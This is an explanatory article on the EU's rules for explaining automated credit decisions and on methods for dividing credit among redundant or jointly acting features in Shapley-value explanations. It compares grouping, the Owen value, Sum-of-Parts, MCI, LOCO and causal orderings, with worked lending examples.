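The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to asking companies to tell people what to change. In February 2025 it ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, and suggested that a company could instead tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

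The lender can't answer that question with Shapley values, but it can by running the model on changed data. For our applicant, it could report that average card utilisation, with everything else the same, would have raised her score from 0.33 to 0.53. The lender would still have to change all five utilisation variables together. In a model that adds up their effects, changing one at a time would raise the score only to 0.37, and utilisation would again look unimportant.

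The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires suppliers to make such a system transparent enough for the companies using it to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the "main elements" of that decision. This article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Like "principal reasons", the phrase "main elements" leaves open whether five measures of card use count as one element or five.

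The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It did not propose delaying Article 86. Article 13's starting date therefore depends on whether, and in what form, the amendment was adopted.

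## Can credit be divided in a way that is both faithful and readable?

Researchers have proposed many ways to make diffuse credit easier to read, but nearly all give up a property of ordinary Shapley values. For example, averaging attributions over retrained models makes a ranking more stable, but the result no longer describes the model in use. Scores based on sufficient sets no longer add up to the change in the output. Most of these methods address redundancy, which is the easier problem. The harder one is a model that really does add up eighty small effects, because no method can accurately report them as three large ones.

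### Treating copies as one player

The simplest remedy is to group features that carry the same information and count each group as one player. In the lending example, two identical income columns get 6 points each and debt gets 8. Grouping the two columns returns the scores to 13 for income and 7 for debt.

Adding up the columns' separate scores gives a different answer, 12 for income and 8 for debt, because the software counted the income columns as two players when it calculated those scores. People often add up scores this way, especially for a category such as home ownership that the data splits into several yes-or-no columns. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls the practice "generally not justified and false", and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) lists it as a common misconception.

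The shortcut is safe in some cases. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that the sum equals the group's own score if the model adds up a separate function of each group and the groups are independent. For marginal scores, the first condition is enough. The rejected applicant's total of −0.20 for card utilisation was safe because that model simply added up its effects.

Adding up scores within groups may also be the practical choice when there are thousands of features. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained networks to predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from gene activity. They added up the genes' scores within each known biological pathway, scaled the totals down because a gene can belong to several pathways, and put the remaining genes in a residual group. To check the result, they looked for published studies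 that linked the top pathways to each disease. This mainly tests plausibility, because the network might not rely on a pathway that is involved in the disease.

### The Owen value

The Owen value keeps a score for every column but makes the group totals come out right. The features still become known in a random order, but the members of a group must come one directly after another. That leaves four orders for the lender's three columns:

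| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Copy adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, copy, debt | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Copy, income, debt | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Debt, income, copy | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Debt, copy, income | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

The two income columns now have 13 points between them. Members' credits always add up to their group's share because the Owen value applies Shapley's rule in two rounds. As *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains, the first round divides the total among the groups, and the second gives each member its average contribution to its own group's share.

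In Shapley's glove market, the same rule gives the two owners of right gloves more if they form a union. Each gets 1/6 of a dollar when they compete. If they join, the group gets 1/2 of a dollar, or 1/4 for each owner.

However, debt still ranks first among the individual columns, with 7 points against 6.5. The Owen value corrects the group totals but not this ranking, so a chart that shows only individual columns would still mislead readers. The chart has to show the group totals too.

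In symbols, let K be the number of groups and g the number of features in the group that contains feature i. The Owen value is

φᵢ = Σ Σ [ |T|! (K − |T| − 1)! / K! ] × [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(T ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ S) ]

where T runs over every set of other groups, with all their members, and S runs over every set of other features in i's own group. If every feature forms its own group, this is just the Shapley value, as *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes.

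Grouping also reduces the computation, because the formula skips every set that mixes parts of several groups. With 100 features in ten groups of ten, it covers 2⁹ × 2⁹ (about 262,000) combinations for each feature, compared with 2⁹⁹ for the ordinary formula.

### Who draws the groups?

Both methods require somebody to choose the groups, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose a lender's model again adds up 81 independent features, with 0.20 from income and 0.01 from each of the others. A chart that sorts the other 80 into eight groups of ten gives each group 0.10, so income ranks first. If the chart uses two groups of forty instead, each group gets 0.40 and income ranks last, even though every total in both charts is correct.

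The analyst can group features using expert knowledge or the data. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) scores whole groups to avoid splitting credit among near-duplicates, and suggests forming the groups from medical codes or by clustering correlated features. Clustering is less open to manipulation, but the analyst still has to decide how strongly two features must be correlated to count as one.

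The choice of groups can matter a lot for images. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, point out that the official SHAP software cuts an image into rectangles, which can split one object or merge two. Their method finds edges in the image and then merges small regions into larger ones, so each coarse group is made up of whole fine groups. They report more precise attributions than those from seven versions of SHAP on five image datasets and one tabular dataset. But the merging depends partly on attributions, so the groups aren't independent of the scores they are supposed to organise.

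*Shapley Sets* (2023) derives the groups from the model instead of having the analyst choose them. Features share one score if the model's value function can't be separated into a part for each. This avoids arbitrary splits of joint effects, but it can produce very large groups. In the lending example, income and debt have a joint effect of 6 points, so they would form a single group with all 20 points, and the applicant would learn nothing from the score.

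The way an analyst codes a single feature can change its score. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income classifier fixed and replaced people's exact ages with the median of an age band. For one person, age's score fell from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank fell from first to fifth. Merging some racial categories could reduce the importance of race almost to zero. A company could use such choices to hide discrimination.

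*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) also put ages into bands, for a random forest trained on census data, but the rankings barely moved. Rerunning LIME on the same data changed its ranking more than the bands did. The paper also notes that replacing an age with a typical value for its band changes the classifier's input. Some of the shift in such experiments may therefore reflect a real change in what is being explained.

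### Why single scores can't describe joint effects

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how well any list of scores can describe a model's output when only some of the features are present. In the smallest version of one of their examples, three features are each on or off and the output is

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃

With all three on, the output is 2. The Shapley values are 0.5, 1 and 0.5 if a missing feature counts as off. An explanation can instead give 1 point to the group {x₁, x₂} and 1 point to the group {x₂, x₃}, with each group counting only when both its members are present. The table compares what these explanations predict for each set of features:

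| Features that are on | True output | Shapley values | Scores of 0, 1 and 0 | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only, or x₃ only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂, or x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total error over all eight sets | | 4 | 2 | 0 |

No choice of three separate scores gets the total error below 2, but two groups reduce it to zero. The Shapley values have a larger total error than the scores 0, 1 and 0 because they must add up to the full output, which makes them too high for most of the smaller sets.

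You et al. prove a lower bound on this total error for larger models of the same form. The bound grew exponentially when they calculated it for increasing numbers of features. They also prove that m groups are enough for zero error if the model is a polynomial with m terms.

The exponential growth exaggerates the problem because the total error covers every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. With 30 features, even an explanation that gives every feature a score of zero has a total error of only 2,048 across about a billion sets, so the average error shrinks as the model grows. The average is also misleading, because nearly all of those sets have an output of zero. The same explanation would miss the entire output when all the features are present.

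You et al. describe the features in these examples as correlated, but the errors come from joint effects and would be the same if the features were independent. Groups help less when features are redundant. If any one of ten copies can produce the output on its own, the polynomial has 1,023 terms, so their theorem guarantees zero error only with up to 1,023 groups.

### A model that predicts from groups

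You and colleagues then build a model, also called Sum-of-Parts, that makes its predictions from groups. It starts with an ordinary trained network and works in three steps:

1. A group generator picks up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the image's patches or the text's tokens. The groups can overlap and differ from one input to the next.
2. The original network, which stays unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone.
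3. A group selector gives each group a weight, often zero, and the output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

For example, if two groups have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the network predicts 0.9 and 0.5 from them, the output is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. The contributions of 0.54 and 0.20 are exact because the model adds them to calculate its output. The generator and selector learn from the correct final answers, so nobody has to label the groups in advance.

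The model had the lowest error among the self-explaining models in the comparison, though it tied with one of them on the text task. But it was less accurate than the network it started from:

| Task | Original network | Sum-of-Parts | FRESH, an earlier self-explaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photos (error rate) | 9.7% | 26.7% | 53.7% |
| Classifying text (error rate) | 31.8% | 36.6% | 38.6% |
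| Estimating properties of the universe (mean squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 | Not tested |

Error on photos nearly tripled, which would rule the model out for many uses. The model also runs the original network once per group, but five groups did about as well as twenty. With two groups, the error rate was 6 percentage points higher than with five.

Since the generator receives the whole input, it could in principle compute the answer and encode it in its choice of groups. The weights would then explain very little. You et al. tested this by training another network to predict a photo's class from the shapes of the groups alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for groups from one rival method.

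Cosmologists used the model to study maps of matter in simulated universes. When the model estimated how much matter a universe contains, empty regions received 50.7% of the weight on average and dense clusters received 34.0%. These percentages are far easier to discuss than scores for thousands of pixels.

The Sum-of-Parts explanation shows exactly how much each group contributed, but not why the generator chose that group or why the network made its prediction from it. A group can also contain a fifth of a photo, with no scores for the parts inside it. The explanation is readable partly because it leaves out the difficult part, which is how the network uses the features within each group.

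### Taking the largest contribution

Another approach is to stop averaging. The rule that Catav and colleagues propose, marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), gives each feature the largest amount that it adds to any set:

MCI(i) = max over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In the example y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), f1 adds most when f2 and f3 are already known, and its score is 0.75. The other two features score 0.25 each. If a scientist adds three copies of f1, each copy also scores 0.75, because the maximum comes from a set that contains none of the other copies, and the scores of f2 and f3 stay the same. The Shapley value of each copy is only 0.15.

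However, the scores no longer add up. Those for the original three features sum to 1.25, but the features together provide only 0.95 bits of information about y. For the lender's applicant, the rule would give 16 to each income column and 10 to debt, out of a total of 20. These scores measure how much each feature can matter, but not what share of the output it accounts for.

Catav and colleagues derive the rule from three requirements. A feature must score at least as much as it adds when included after all the others, removing other features must never raise its score, and the scores must be as small as the first two requirements allow. The set of features that produces the maximum can also be informative, because it shows a scientist the context in which the feature matters. But Catav and colleagues designed the rule to study a phenomenon through data, not to explain one trained model.

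Later papers criticise the rule on several grounds. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) prove in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that its local and global scores can't agree. Suppose that for half of all applicants, income adds 10 points when it comes before debt and nothing when it comes after. For the other half, it adds nothing when it comes before debt and 10 points when it comes after. Income's largest contribution is 10 for every applicant, so the local scores average 10. The global score is only 5, because income adds an average of 5 points across all applicants in either position. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it uses only averages.

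Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, raise three more objections. The rule requires a new model for every set of features, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of features. It also underrates correlated features that have a joint effect. If a set includes a feature's partner, the partner already carries some of the feature's information, and if the set leaves the partner out, the joint effect is lost. Finally, the rule can give credit to a feature that has no relationship with the outcome.

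An example from Harel and colleagues shows how that last problem can arise. Smoking causes cancer and also makes people chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. Earache has nothing to do with cancer. But among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers, so earache helps predict cancer once gum-chewing is known. A rule that scores each feature by its largest contribution will give earache a positive score because of that case. The Shapley value would credit earache too, though it would average that case with others.

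Janssen and colleagues suggest a rule that takes less computation, because each score needs only two sets of features instead of exponentially many. The rule removes from the other features everything that could predict the feature of interest, then measures how much that feature adds to what remains. When the rule scores income, a copy of income has nothing left after the removal, so it doesn't lower income's score. The same holds when the rule scores the copy. The rule's guarantees hold for normally distributed data, but real data may not allow such a clean removal. The scores also don't add up to a fixed total.

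### Correcting for correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman try to repair LOCO, which measures how much worse a model predicts without a feature. In a linear model, LOCO is the product of two numbers:

LOCO = β² × (the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict)

In a linear model, LOCO makes correlated features look unimportant because it multiplies a feature's squared coefficient by the variance that the other features can't predict. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 5, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the only other feature. The other feature leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the first feature's variance unpredicted, so LOCO is 5² × 0.19 = 4.75. Dividing by 0.19 gives 25, the value LOCO would have without the correlation.

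This normalised LOCO is simple, but it is undefined for identical features, where it becomes zero divided by zero. Near copies magnify estimation errors. At a correlation of 0.999, the divisor is about 0.002, so an error of 0.01 in the LOCO estimate becomes an error of 5.

The division doesn't fully remove the effect of correlation in non-linear models. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore also define a decorrelated LOCO, the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of all the others. To calculate it, an analyst combines each value of the feature with every value of the other features, including combinations that rarely or never occur.

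They call this correction a "Faustian bargain" because it replaces one distortion with others. Like marginal Shapley values, it relies on the model's predictions in regions with little data, where they are mostly guesswork. It also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the fitted model. The bias in ordinary LOCO is roughly proportional to the square of the model's error, so a small error does little harm, but the bias in the decorrelated version is proportional to the error itself. They recommend a slightly modified LOCO as the simplest and most reliable option.

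Whether a measure of importance should ignore correlation depends on what the reader wants to know. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, while the neighbourhood adds something new. Someone who wants to know what each feature contributes that no other feature does should give less credit to the two that overlap, but someone who only wants to know which features are useful for prediction should not reduce their credit for overlapping.

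Reyero Lobo and colleagues require a feature to score zero exactly when it provides no information that the others lack. Shapley values fail this test because they give credit to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one. But the requirement would also give two identical columns zero each. To avoid that result, the researchers assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, so duplicates have to be dealt with before their method is applied. They suggest that analysts filter out repeated features or pick one to represent each group.

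### Putting causes first

If an analyst knows which features cause which, they can use asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Frye and colleagues introduced these values in 2020, and van de Wiel and colleagues used them in their study of colorectal cancer, where genes affect the stage of the disease, which in turn affects the risk of relapse.

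Suppose the variables are genes (G), disease stage (D) and others such as age (C), and genes must come before disease stage. Only three of the six possible orders qualify: GDC, GCD and CGD. Disease stage gets credit only for what it adds once the genes are known, and the genes get credit for any effect they have through disease stage. When researchers imposed this order in one simulation, genes went from half as important as disease stage to twice as important.

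The method can also settle the order of the lender's two income columns. Suppose a clerk fills in the second column by copying the first, so the original must come before the copy. Three orders remain:

| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Copy adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, copy, debt | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Income, debt, copy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Debt, income, copy | 16 | 0 | 4 |
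| Average | 12 | 0 | 8 |

Income is back at the top of the list, and the scores still add up to 20. Income has 12 points instead of 13 because it still comes before debt in two thirds of the orders.

The method gives up symmetry, so two columns with identical information can have very different scores. That is reasonable if the causal order is right, but a wrong order makes the scores wrong, and readers can't detect the mistake from the scores alone. Van de Wiel and colleagues also argue that the method needs conditional values, because it makes little sense to account for the direction of an effect while ignoring the correlation it produces. That brings back the burden of modelling how the features depend on each other.

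Dividing credit by causal order may also not suit the reader's question. The asymmetric scores help a researcher who wants to trace a disease back to its origins, but if a lender used them to explain its own model, they could credit a remote cause that the model never uses.

### Shorter lists and better sampling

Many tools shorten an explanation by calculating every score and then hiding the small ones. The method that Jialai She proposed in *Beyond Additivity* builds the limit into the calculation instead. It looks for an increasing function T and a set of scores β so that, for every set S of features,

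T(v(S)) ≈ Σ T(βⱼ) for the features j in S

with no more than s non-zero scores. The user chooses s. For example, if two features are worth 3 and 4 separately and 5 together, their values don't add up, but their squares do: 9 + 16 = 25. Squaring would therefore be a suitable T.

The method produces global scores. She argues that a hard limit on the number of nonzero scores is better than a lasso-style penalty, which shrinks all the scores and often picks the wrong features when they are correlated. The limit should help when most features don't matter. But the scores add up only after the transformation, so a reader can't treat 3 and 4 as shares of 5. For a model with 81 real effects, a limit of ten would assign zero to 71 features that the model uses. If several columns are copies, a low limit must drop some of them, although the data give no reason to choose one copy over another.

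*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sampling method that leaves any dilution in place, although it sounds like a remedy. The method assumes that the features are roughly normally distributed, estimates their correlations, and samples sets of largely redundant features less often. It then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, so its target is still the ordinary conditional Shapley value.

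In one experiment by El Hamdi and colleagues, four features had correlations of about 0.99, and the outcome depended only on the first. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over all four. Two other versions of SHAP gave most of it to one or two features, which they call "feature collapse". They regard the even spread as more faithful because the four features share nearly the same information. But the method that gave nearly all the credit to the first feature came closer to showing what the outcome depends on.

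### Reporting joint effects

Instead of hiding redundancy inside the scores, an explanation can show it by reporting SHAP interaction values. For the lender's applicant, the conditional main and joint effects are:

| Part of the explanation | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | 11 |
| Copy of income | 11 |
| Debt | 5 |
| Income and its copy together | −13 |
| Income and debt together | 3 |
| Copy and debt together | 3 |
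| Total | 20 |

The −13 indicates that the two income columns overlap. Readers can see that each column is important but that having both adds little, which one score per column cannot show. Income also receives much more credit than debt.

Crediting pairs of features as well as single features makes an explanation long. Three columns need six numbers, one for each column and one for each pair, and 81 features have 3,240 pairs. Including larger combinations makes the list longer still, unless only a few matter and a sparse method, like those used for text, can find them.

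*Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the Υ-value, a simpler way to warn readers about joint effects. It shows how many features must be known before a prediction becomes strong. A reader who learns that a fraud alert needs six pieces of evidence together is less likely to name one of them as the cause. Readers can't tell from the Υ-value which six are needed, so it can only supplement the scores.

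### Models that are readable by design

A developer can avoid post-hoc explanations by choosing a model that people can inspect, such as the additive models whose curves data scientists read more accurately than SHAP charts. Because the curves are the model itself, they show exactly how it uses each feature.

Additive models can't represent joint effects unless the developer adds terms for them. For example, no sum of three separate curves, one per feature, can match x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ for all eight subsets of the features. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task, since a credit-scoring model may need few joint effects while an image classifier needs a great many.

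Readable models can also mislead when features are redundant. As Harel and colleagues point out, the lasso and ridge regression can split the weight of identical features differently, so someone who looked at only one of these models could draw the wrong conclusion about what matters in the data. Removing duplicate features before training helps more than switching to a readable model and leaving them in.

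### What each remedy gives up

We can compare most of the remedies directly using the lender's applicant, whose total is 20 points. The data contains income, an exact copy of income, and debt.

| Remedy | Income, copy and debt | What it gives up or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 6, 6 and 8 | A ranking that survives duplication |
| One player per group | 13 together, and 7 | Scores for single columns; someone must choose the groups |
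| Owen value | 6.5, 6.5 and 7 | Symmetry between features in different groups; someone must choose the groups |
| Largest contribution (MCI) | 16, 16 and 10 | Scores that add up to the output, and agreement between local and global scores |
| Normalised LOCO | Undefined for exact copies | Scores that add up, and reliable estimates for near copies |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 12, 0 and 8 | Symmetry; someone must know the causal order |
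| Pairwise interaction values | 11, 11 and 5, plus joint effects of −13, 3 and 3 | A single score for each feature |
| Sparse isotonic regression | Depends on the limit the user sets | Small effects, and additivity on the original scale |
| Corr-SHAP | 6, 6 and 8 | No property of the Shapley value, but the dilution remains |
| Sum-of-Parts | Not comparable, because it is a new model | Accuracy, and scores within groups |
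| Additive models | Depends on how training splits the weight | Joint effects, unless the developer adds them |
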